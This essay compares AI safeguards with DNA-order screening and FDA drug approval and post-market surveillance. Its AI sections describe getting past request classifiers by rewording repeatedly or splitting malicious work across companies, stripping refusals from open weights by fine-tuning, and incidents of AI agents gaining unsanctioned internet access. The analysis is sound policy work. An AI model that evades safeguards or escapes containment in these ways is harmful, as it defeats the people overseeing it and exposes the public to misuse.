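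False alarms are an even bigger problem in screening AI requests than in screening DNA orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service answers 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would stop 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones. A DNA company can have an expert look into each flag. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each flagged request, the AI company would need more than 3,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and its customers expect an answer in seconds. The classifier therefore has to refuse requests without human review, including the honest ones it wrongly flags.

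Anthropic's search for further incidents gives real numbers of a similar kind. It scanned about 481 million records, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then read the flagged records, which led back to the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, or about 1.3 million flagged records per relevant run. Using Claude made the search possible, but it also meant that an Anthropic model was judging the behaviour of Anthropic's models.

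Refused users can also reword a request and try again with little effort. If a classifier misses 5% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that detects a topic once will usually detect it again. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests is a better defence, but it works only if the company knows who the customer is and can stop them from opening another.

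The comparison with the DNA trade weakens further when a request can't be checked against a list. A supplier can check a DNA order this way because its sequence has a fairly definite meaning. A question about a weakness in a web server may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it. Anthropic's classifiers block categories such as writing malware, which catches obvious cases, but an attacker can break the work into innocent-looking questions and spread them across several companies. George Church's clearinghouse would have looked for DNA orders split up in this way, but an AI version would require companies to share their customers' conversations.

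The analogy holds up best in biology, where specialists can name most of the dangerous topics, but even there the checks have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The number of conversations is weak evidence of danger, since the contractors were doing paid work for the company. The exception is still odd, because the anthrax letters are the best-known reason to screen insiders as well as strangers.

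### Open weights and the benchtop machine

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see the requests users send to downloaded copies. The nearest equivalent in biology is the benchtop DNA synthesiser. Manufacturers can design new synthesisers to require approval for each job, but no one has a reliable way to build such a check into model weights. Users can remove any classifier that comes with the download, and with modest further training they can also stop the model from refusing requests.

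*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models from ten major developers on dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from fewer than 10% of the questions to almost all of them, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. A low refusal rate does not necessarily make a model dangerous, since a weak model's answers may be useless, and many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller. But users who intend harm have good reason to choose the model that refuses least, and the best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months.

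Specialised biology models make the problem worse because they are small, so controls on the largest developers would hardly affect them. *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the research could lead to new treatments for resistant infections.

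### RAND's comparison with genetic engineering

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer sees three similarities between AI and genetic engineering. Private groups lead the work but look to national and international bodies for principles, researchers themselves warn of the risks, and both fields combine heavy funding with hopes of enormous benefits. He also sees three differences. Genetic engineers nearly always handle physical things, such as cell cultures, which existing laws cover. They broadly agreed on the risks, whereas AI researchers do not. He also classes AI as having both civilian and military uses, but genetic engineering as having only civilian ones.

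Vermeer explains that this last distinction, which looks strange given the Soviet weapons programme, describes policy at the time of Asilomar, and he treats biological weapons separately. The point about physical things is more useful. He thinks the nuclear model may suit AI if dangerous systems need a lot of resources and have physical parts that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he prefers the genetic engineering model, in which trusted bodies such as NIST and the National Academies help researchers agree on norms.

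His own history gives reasons to doubt that norms would be enough. The 1974 pause held in a small field with a narrow technical question. By 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, the field was larger and commercial interests were stronger. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped it. AI in 2026 is closer to the 2018 case. Vermeer predicted that a moratorium on AI would fail without agreement on the risks, but said a frightening incident might change this. The incidents of 2026 have so far led only to brief, separate pauses.

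Vermeer also warns governments against relying on control of software or model weights. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Motivated users obtained it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted into the 2010s and beyond. The warning applies fully to published weights but much less to a model that stays on the developer's servers, because customers never receive the software and the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

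### Guarding the physical step

If governments can't control every model, they can instead control the physical step that turns a model's advice into harm. In biology this means screening DNA orders. An attacker still needs the molecule, whether the design came from a closed model, an open one, a stolen one or a textbook. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than AI users, screening orders doesn't require reading private conversations, and researchers keep the full use of their models. Refusing an honest customer's order delays their work, while a classifier that refuses a biology student's question can cut off a whole line of study.

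The physical step also still gives a lot of protection. A *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article in July found that anyone trying to make a biological weapon with AI still faces many hurdles, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. It also quoted an expert who expected the risk to be much greater within a year unless someone intervened.

One argument against relying on screening alone is that it does not yet bind privately funded buyers or cover older machines. AI may also weaken the barriers that screening depends on. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate design software, experiment planning and automated laboratories. A person without laboratory skills might then order the whole process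 as a service. GovAI's biosafety paper puts more emphasis on accidents by people with no bad intentions, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who take on ambitious experiments with AI's help. Screening might not stop them, since a plausible customer ordering an ordinary sequence raises no flag.

The two kinds of control can support each other. If a classifier stops nine out of ten would-be attackers and a DNA supplier independently stops nine out of ten of the rest, one in a hundred gets through both. If attackers switch to an unguarded open model, only the supplier's screening remains, and one in ten gets through. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) similarly calls for measures across society to complement safeguards on models. In *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND researchers also reject reliance on any single safeguard and would combine limits on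 access with screening, detection of misuse and deterrence. Developers have an interest in sharing the burden with DNA companies, but the calculation above supports their case, especially once capable open models exist.

Many harms from AI, including fraud, surveillance, propaganda and cyberattacks, need only a computer and involve no physical step. In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent to a DNA order as a point of control is the vulnerable program. Its makers can repair it, but the repair has to reach millions of owners rather than a few hundred suppliers. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times reports that programmers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Systems that used the tool therefore stayed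 exposed for months after the fix.

Loss of control is the hardest case for this approach. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July did not need to buy anything or handle any material. A regulator that oversaw only laboratories and DNA suppliers would have had nothing to inspect, and the developer's containment would have been the only barrier.

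## How drugs are tested and approved before sale

Drug regulators judge the finished product, whereas nuclear inspectors and DNA suppliers control ingredients. A company may not sell a new drug until regulators accept its evidence. American law took 56 years to reach that point. It first controlled drugs after sale, then moved control earlier twice, each time after a disaster.

### From honest labels to permission

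The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let companies sell almost any medicine as long as the label was truthful. Labels had to declare ingredients such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine. Officials could act only once a product was on the market, and they had to go to court to do so. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a worthless cancer treatment, that the law banned false statements about a drug's contents but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned fraudulent promises the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

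In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required it to. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. Inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but the rest had already caused the deaths.

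Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In 1960 and 1961, that arrangement kept thalidomide off the American market largely because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, persisted. An American company had applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had only 17 known cases, although the American company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients, ostensibly for research.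 The 1938 law barely regulated such trials.

The Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962 dealt with both weaknesses. The FDA now had to approve a drug before its sale, and a company needed clearance before testing it on people. The law also required proof that a drug worked, though this had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices for years and objected to patients paying for useless medicines, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass the law.

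### The gates a new drug passes

A company tests a compound on cells and animals, then sends the FDA an "investigational new drug" application. Human trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. A first trial on a few dozen people can therefore still begin without the FDA's explicit approval, but a drug can no longer go on sale that way. An independent ethics committee must also approve each trial.

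The trials usually have three phases. The last column of the table comes from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, which counted how many drug projects advanced from each stage to the next between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main question | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100, mostly healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
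| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | About 300–3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment, and what are the common side effects? | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use? | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares shows that about 8% of projects that reached human trials ended in an approved product. Companies abandon most of the failed projects themselves, usually after phase 2, and the FDA formally rejects few.

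FDA reviewers often rerun the company's analysis using individual patients' data, and inspectors visit the factory and some of the hospitals. The agency may also consult a panel of outside experts. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026).

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, which it writes into the label along with the dose and the known risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for those uses. To add a use to the label, the company needs new evidence.

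*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of proposals to license AI models in a similar way, calls this system approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Many other rules require tests without giving the regulator a veto, or restrict market entry without requiring tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other, because the regulator can insist on proper methods when it needs the results for its own decision.

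### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or reject one that works. Statisticians call these type 1 and type 2 errors. Trials produce both, because luck can leave more survivors in one group of patients than in another even if the drug does nothing. At the usual significance level, a useless drug looks convincingly better than the treatment it is tested against in 2.5% of trials. Researchers often quote 5%, which also counts the trials in which the drug looks convincingly worse.

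A trial's power is its chance of detecting a benefit that really exists. Companies normally aim for 80% or 90%. Suppose that 20% of patients with some disease die within a year on the usual treatment, and a new drug would cut this to 15%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two death rates, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The z values come from the bell curve and are 1.96 for a significance level of 2.5% and 0.84 for a power of 80%. That gives

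n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The company therefore needs about 1,800 patients in two groups. Testing a drug with half the benefit would take about four times as many. The table compares some possible rules for the first drug.

| Rule | Patients | Useless drugs that pass, per 10,000 tested | Chance of rejecting the good drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, 80% power | 1,800 | 250 | 20% |
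| One trial, 90% power | 2,400 | 250 | 10% |
| Two trials, each with 80% power, and both must succeed | 3,600 | 6 | 36% |
| One large trial with a significance level of 0.0625% | 3,600 | 6 | 23% |

Requiring a second trial cuts false approvals about fortyfold, but it doubles the number of patients and raises the chance of rejecting a good drug. In theory, one large trial with a much stricter significance level does better than two ordinary ones. The argument for two trials is that they can involve different doctors, hospitals and patients. If doctors in one trial can guess who received the drug and treat those patients differently, adding patients will not remove the error, but a second trial may expose it.

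In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, although it had cut the risk of death or worsening disease by 48%. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026) reports that the cancer took a median of 6.8 months to worsen with the drug and 4.4 months without it. The FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer and had told the company so in May 2025. The company's main analysis that year gave a p-value of 0.057 for survival, meaning that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large in 5.7% of trials, just over the usual 5% threshold. The rejection may turn out to be a type 2 error, since a separate Chinese trial found a 26% lower risk of death. But if the FDA approved every drug that narrowly missed the threshold, the threshold would no longer limit type 1 errors.

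Three months earlier the agency had taken the opposite risk. Its reviewers wanted to reject the melanoma therapy Tudriqev for a third time, partly because the drug's trial had no comparison group. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that a senior official overruled them after outside experts voted 10–3 in the drug's favour. He used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it finishes proving the benefit. The first results of the confirmatory trial are due in September 2030.

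### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Trials are better at showing whether a drug works than at finding rare harms. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still consistent with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company that sees no liver failure among 3,000 patients still cannot exclude a rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

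A rarer harm will probably go unnoticed. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. If two million people later take the drug, about 200 will be harmed. The company would need 30,000 patients to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Many drugs reach the market with less evidence than that. For long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines recommend testing the drug on about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a year. Even if none of those 100 people has a particular delayed harm, by the rule of three it could still affect 3 in 100 users. Harms that resemble a common illness, such as the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx, are even harder to detect because doctors expect to see some cases anyway.

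### The dispute over lost drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Using a model based on the earlier years, he estimated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. He also thought doctors had quickly stopped prescribing medicines that didn't work, so the law saved patients little. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

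In the same year the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs reached British patients years earlier, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". One of his main examples was practolol, a heart drug he thought could save about 10,000 American lives a year. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The American delay may have led to deaths that practolol would have prevented, but it certainly spared some Americans serious injuries.

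Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared research productivity, the number of new drugs per dollar of research, in the United States and Britain, which had no such law. During the 1960s, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They attributed the difference to American regulation. On their account, the law caused only part of the decline that Peltzman blamed on it.

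His claim about useless drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law also applied to products approved since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some had been on sale for decades, so doctors had not been quick to drop them. A count of new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. Dranove and Meltzer found in 1994 that important drugs went through development and approval faster than minor ones, so the losses probably fell more heavily on the minor ones.

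Much of the lag disappeared without the FDA lowering its standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Nearly two-thirds of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 reached Americans first. This suggests that slow paperwork had caused a good part of the delay, but the comparison leaves out drugs that no company tried to develop.

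Faster reviews can also let unsafe drugs through. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fees companies pay the FDA had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by speeding up access to drugs, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that proved unsafe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says the fees also give companies leverage over the FDA.

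Other economists have asked whether every disease should have the same significance level. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, based on how deadly the disease is and how good its existing treatments are. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the best significance level was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

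Their principle is sound, because wrongly rejecting a good drug harms a dying patient with no other treatment much more than it harms someone with a mild rash. The exact figures are less reliable. If only one in ten candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer works, a 25% significance level would let through more than twice as many useless drugs as good ones. Doctors would have to choose among them without knowing which ones worked, and insurers would have to pay for them.

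### Evidence that companies would not have gathered

Peltzman weighed the loss of drugs that companies never sold against the benefit of patients not buying useless ones. This comparison leaves out most of the value of what doctors now know about the drugs that were approved. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator usually demands more proof before a launch than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more trials. Those trials account for most of the cost of regulation.

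The AI Now Institute considers this production of knowledge an even better lesson than safety. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This view gives the FDA a little too much credit. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency's testing standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers shaped its system of phases.

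Dietary supplements offer a rough comparison. Since 1994 American companies have been able to sell them without proving that they work, and few companies run large trials. In a publicly funded trial of about 3,000 older people, ginkgo, a herbal extract that had already been sold for years as a memory aid, did not prevent dementia.

Early results also mislead experts. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which phase 3 trials contradicted promising phase 2 results. In 21 of them the product failed to show the expected benefit, and in seven of those it also proved less safe than expected. Without a rule requiring further trials, some of these products would probably have gone on sale after phase 2.

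Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, companies made study results public later, on average, than the one-year legal limit.

### One trial or two

The 1962 law calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA took the plural to mean two successful trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or laboratory data on how the drug acts. Kaplan found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. AJMC (2026) points out that cancer and rare-disease drugs already often won approval on a single trial, so a looser rule mainly affects drugs for common diseases.

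Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally require one trial with confirmatory evidence. At the time, Vinay Prasad ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary was the agency's commissioner. They put the cost of one decisive trial at $30 million to $150 million. They accept that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that this matters mostly when companies test inert substances. Companies, they say, now understand much better how their products work. They also argue that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers would scrutinise a single trial more closely.

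Their statistical argument depends on how many of the drugs in final trials really work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs in trials with 80% power. If 50 of them work, a one-trial rule lets through 40 good drugs and about one useless one. If only ten work, it lets through eight good drugs and about two useless ones, whereas a two-trial rule would let through six good drugs and almost no useless ones. About four in ten drugs fail at phase 3, according to BIO, which suggests that understanding a drug's mechanism is not yet enough to tell whether it works. Prasad and Makary are right about design, but that is a reason to require good trials, however many are required.

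Investors were pleased. BioSpace's *It's Official* quotes analysts who expected better odds of approval and lower costs. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that Prasad and Makary gave no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they predicted. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were troubled by how the agency had developed and announced the policy, and *It's Official* says the policy had pushed out at least one senior FDA official.

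Prasad left at the end of April and Makary in May. Representative Diana DeGette said in a July statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that the FDA's regulations forbid it to announce policy in journal articles. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reported that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, had just written to her that two earlier articles by Prasad and Makary did not state FDA policy. His letter did not specifically address the one-trial article.

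FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is more cautious. It describes one trial with confirmatory evidence as a route for all kinds of disease, but not as the default. A company can combine a sound trial with strong outside evidence, or a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase results. The second option resembles the large, strict trial in the table, since it calls for strong statistical results on outcomes such as survival. The draft is stricter than its 2019 predecessor in always requiring confirmatory evidence; the earlier version suggested that a single large trial could count as two.

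Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no clear reduction in the burden of proof and predicts that decisions will vary between the agency's divisions. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) argues that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Both readings are plausible, because the draft leaves the judgement to reviewers. Companies are likely to favour the second reading, since skipping a second trial could save them $100 million.

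### Faster reviews and tailor-made treatments

Makary also tried to shorten the final review. In June 2025 he launched a voucher that promised drugs serving national priorities a review in one or two months, overseen by a council of political appointees. Of the 22 drugs that received a voucher, 12 had won approval by mid-November 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The same article cites a Reuters report that the agency had quietly shelved the program and that the council had stopped working. An FDA spokesperson said the program was continuing, though the agency has issued no vouchers since Makary left. Patients with serious illnesses benefit from a review ten months shorter, but political appointees are poorly placed to resist pressure to approve a popular drug, and what happened to drugs approved near deadlines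 is a reason for caution.

For treatments made for one patient or a handful, even a single ordinary trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a February FDA draft that offers a separate route for such therapies, in which a company would rely heavily on the biological reason to expect a benefit. This exception is sensible where too few patients exist for a trial, but it becomes risky if companies begin to define common diseases as collections of rare ones.

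The FDA, which must make these judgements, has lost many of its experienced people. It lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025, and at least ten people led its two main review centres between January 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is to replace him as acting commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner* (2026). She or a later commissioner could rewrite the non-binding June draft, but only Congress could remove the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works.

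## How drugs are watched after approval

Trials cannot reveal every harm a medicine will cause, so regulators keep collecting evidence after they approve it and act on what they find, a process called post-market surveillance.

Most of the trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Trials that small can easily miss a rare harm, and six months is too short to reveal one that takes a year to develop. Companies test few combinations with other medicines and tend to leave out pregnant women, the very old and people with several illnesses, though doctors will later prescribe the drug to some of them. Propulsid, a heartburn drug on sale in the United States from 1993, could fatally disturb the heartbeat, mostly in people who had other heart risks or were taking certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs.

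### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx was expected to cause fewer stomach ulcers in arthritis patients than older drugs such as ibuprofen. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, by which time about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. Kweder, a senior official in the FDA office that approves new drugs, told a Senate hearing in November 2004 that these patients had shown no extra risk of heart attack or stroke. At the same hearing, David Graham (2004), a scientist in the agency's drug safety office, testified that one Merck trial before approval had found nearly seven times the usual heart attack risk. Both may be right, since a risk that appears in one small trial can disappear when analysts pool that trial with others.

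Merck next compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In November 2000 it reported fewer stomach problems with Vioxx but about five times as many heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, because untreated patients would have been in too much pain to stay, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck said naproxen was preventing them. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose, prevents about one in three at best. But the patients had only about two dozen heart attacks in total, so chance could have widened the gap.

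The FDA changed the label 17 months later, in April 2002. The new text described the heart attacks, though not in the "Warnings" section, and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham says doctors went on prescribing that dose just as often.

Graham was meanwhile working with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer that runs its own hospitals, to compare patients' records. After nearly three years, his team found that patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death of those on its main rival, Celebrex. For patients on low-dose Vioxx, the risk was 1.5 times as high as on Celebrex. Graham testified that managers pressed him to drop his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose. Kweder said that colleagues had raised scientific objections and that Graham revised the conclusion voluntarily.

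A trial settled the question. Merck gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Each year, about 1.5 in 100 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 0.8 in 100 on the placebo. NEJM Clinician reports that the extra risk appeared in people who had taken the drug for more than 18 months. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. By then, more than 80 million patients had taken it and its annual sales had passed $2.5 billion, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

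Those rates explain why doctors had not noticed. A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra case every three years, among people old enough to have heart attacks anyway.

Graham's team estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham thought this far too low and reached 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks found in Merck's trials. That range may be too high, because people in trials took the drug every day and many buyers did not. Kweder credited the discovery to the FDA, which had insisted that Merck watch for heart problems in its long trials. The monitoring did matter, but the discovery came from the colon trial, which Merck ran to find a new use for the drug.

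### What Congress changed in 2007

Graham blamed the FDA's structure, in which the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about its harms, and the safety office could only try to persuade it. He also objected that officials wanted 95% certainty of harm before acting, just as they wanted 95% certainty of benefit before approving a drug. He slightly misdescribed the statistics, since passing the usual 5% test does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drug is harmful. His main point is still sound, because a strict threshold protects patients from useless drugs before approval but leaves them exposed afterwards while evidence of harm builds up.

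Until Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007, the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a warning with the company, and its main threat was to take the drug off the market. The act let the agency order new warnings, require safety studies after approval and restrict how a drug reaches patients. It also required the FDA to build a system for searching health records and to publish possible new risks every quarter. It did not give the safety office the power to act on its own.

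### From a report to a withdrawal

Spontaneous reports are the weakest evidence the FDA has, but often the earliest. Anyone can report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug, without having to show that the drug caused the illness. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, while companies must pass on what they hear, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and unexpected. Reports on medicines went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), began to replace FAERS and six others. According to the FDA, the seven databases together took in about 6 million reports a year.

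The FDA can also search for harms itself through Sentinel, which it launched in full in 2016 after a pilot. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends each one the same query and receives totals instead of names. For example, it can ask how many people started a drug and how many of those later went to hospital with bleeding. The records include people who took the drug and came to no harm, so analysts can calculate how often the harm occurs.

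Soon after the FDA approved the blood thinner Pradaxa in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. A search of the pilot system found that new users of Pradaxa were no more likely to bleed than new users of warfarin, the older drug it was replacing. Doctors expected bleeding with warfarin, so they seldom reported it. But the search made little allowance for differences between the two groups of patients. Graham later led a more careful study of about 134,000 older patients, which found fewer strokes and deaths with Pradaxa than with warfarin, but 28% more serious bleeding in the stomach and gut.

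When records can't settle a question, the FDA can require a new study. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* distinguishes a postmarketing requirement, which has a deadline the company must meet, from a postmarketing commitment, which the company offers voluntarily. The 2007 act lets the FDA fine a company that neglects a required safety study up to $10 million in one proceeding, which is what Merck earned from Vioxx in about a day and a half.

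Doctors may ignore a new label warning. The most prominent kind is the boxed warning, which appears in a black frame at the top of the label. In 1998 the FDA strengthened Propulsid's boxed warning, and the company wrote to doctors about it. Researchers then studied patients in three health programmes. The share of Propulsid users who had a condition or took another drug that made it dangerous for them was 26% to 60%, depending on the programme, in the year before the change and 24% to 58% in the year after. The manufacturer stopped ordinary sales in 2000.

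Restricted distribution is harder to ignore. Under a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), the FDA can allow sale only through certified doctors and pharmacies, or only to patients who have had a test. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it for a blood cancer. Pharmacies may dispense only four weeks' supply of thalidomide at a time, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Such rules can also keep a drug from people who need it. In 2025 the FDA dropped the restrictions on clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, after psychiatrists had complained for years that patients lost their treatment over missing paperwork.

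Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did, partly because the FDA's formal procedure gives them a right to a hearing. Sales can also stop temporarily. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, describes how the leukaemia drug Iclusig left the market in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots and returned two months later. Regulators who know of the same harm may act years apart. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver, left the British market in December 1997 and the American one in March 2000.

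### How analysts find a signal

No one could spot a new pattern by reading millions of reports one at a time. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposes a simple calculation for finding drugs whose reports mention a particular harm unusually often.

| | Reports of liver injury | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | A = 20 | B = 1,980 | 2,000 |
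| All other drugs | C = 1,000 | D = 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of liver injuries in each row:

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)] = 0.01 / 0.001 = 10

Liver injury takes up ten times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of everyone else's. With only 20 cases, luck could account for some of this. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft, gives a formula for the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio:

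s = √(1/A + 1/C − 1/(A + B) − 1/(C + D)) ≈ 0.22

The 95% range runs from PRR / e^(1.96s) to PRR × e^(1.96s), or from about 6.4 to 15.5, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Evans and colleagues treated a drug and a harm as a signal if the pair had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would give, and in this example it is about 159.

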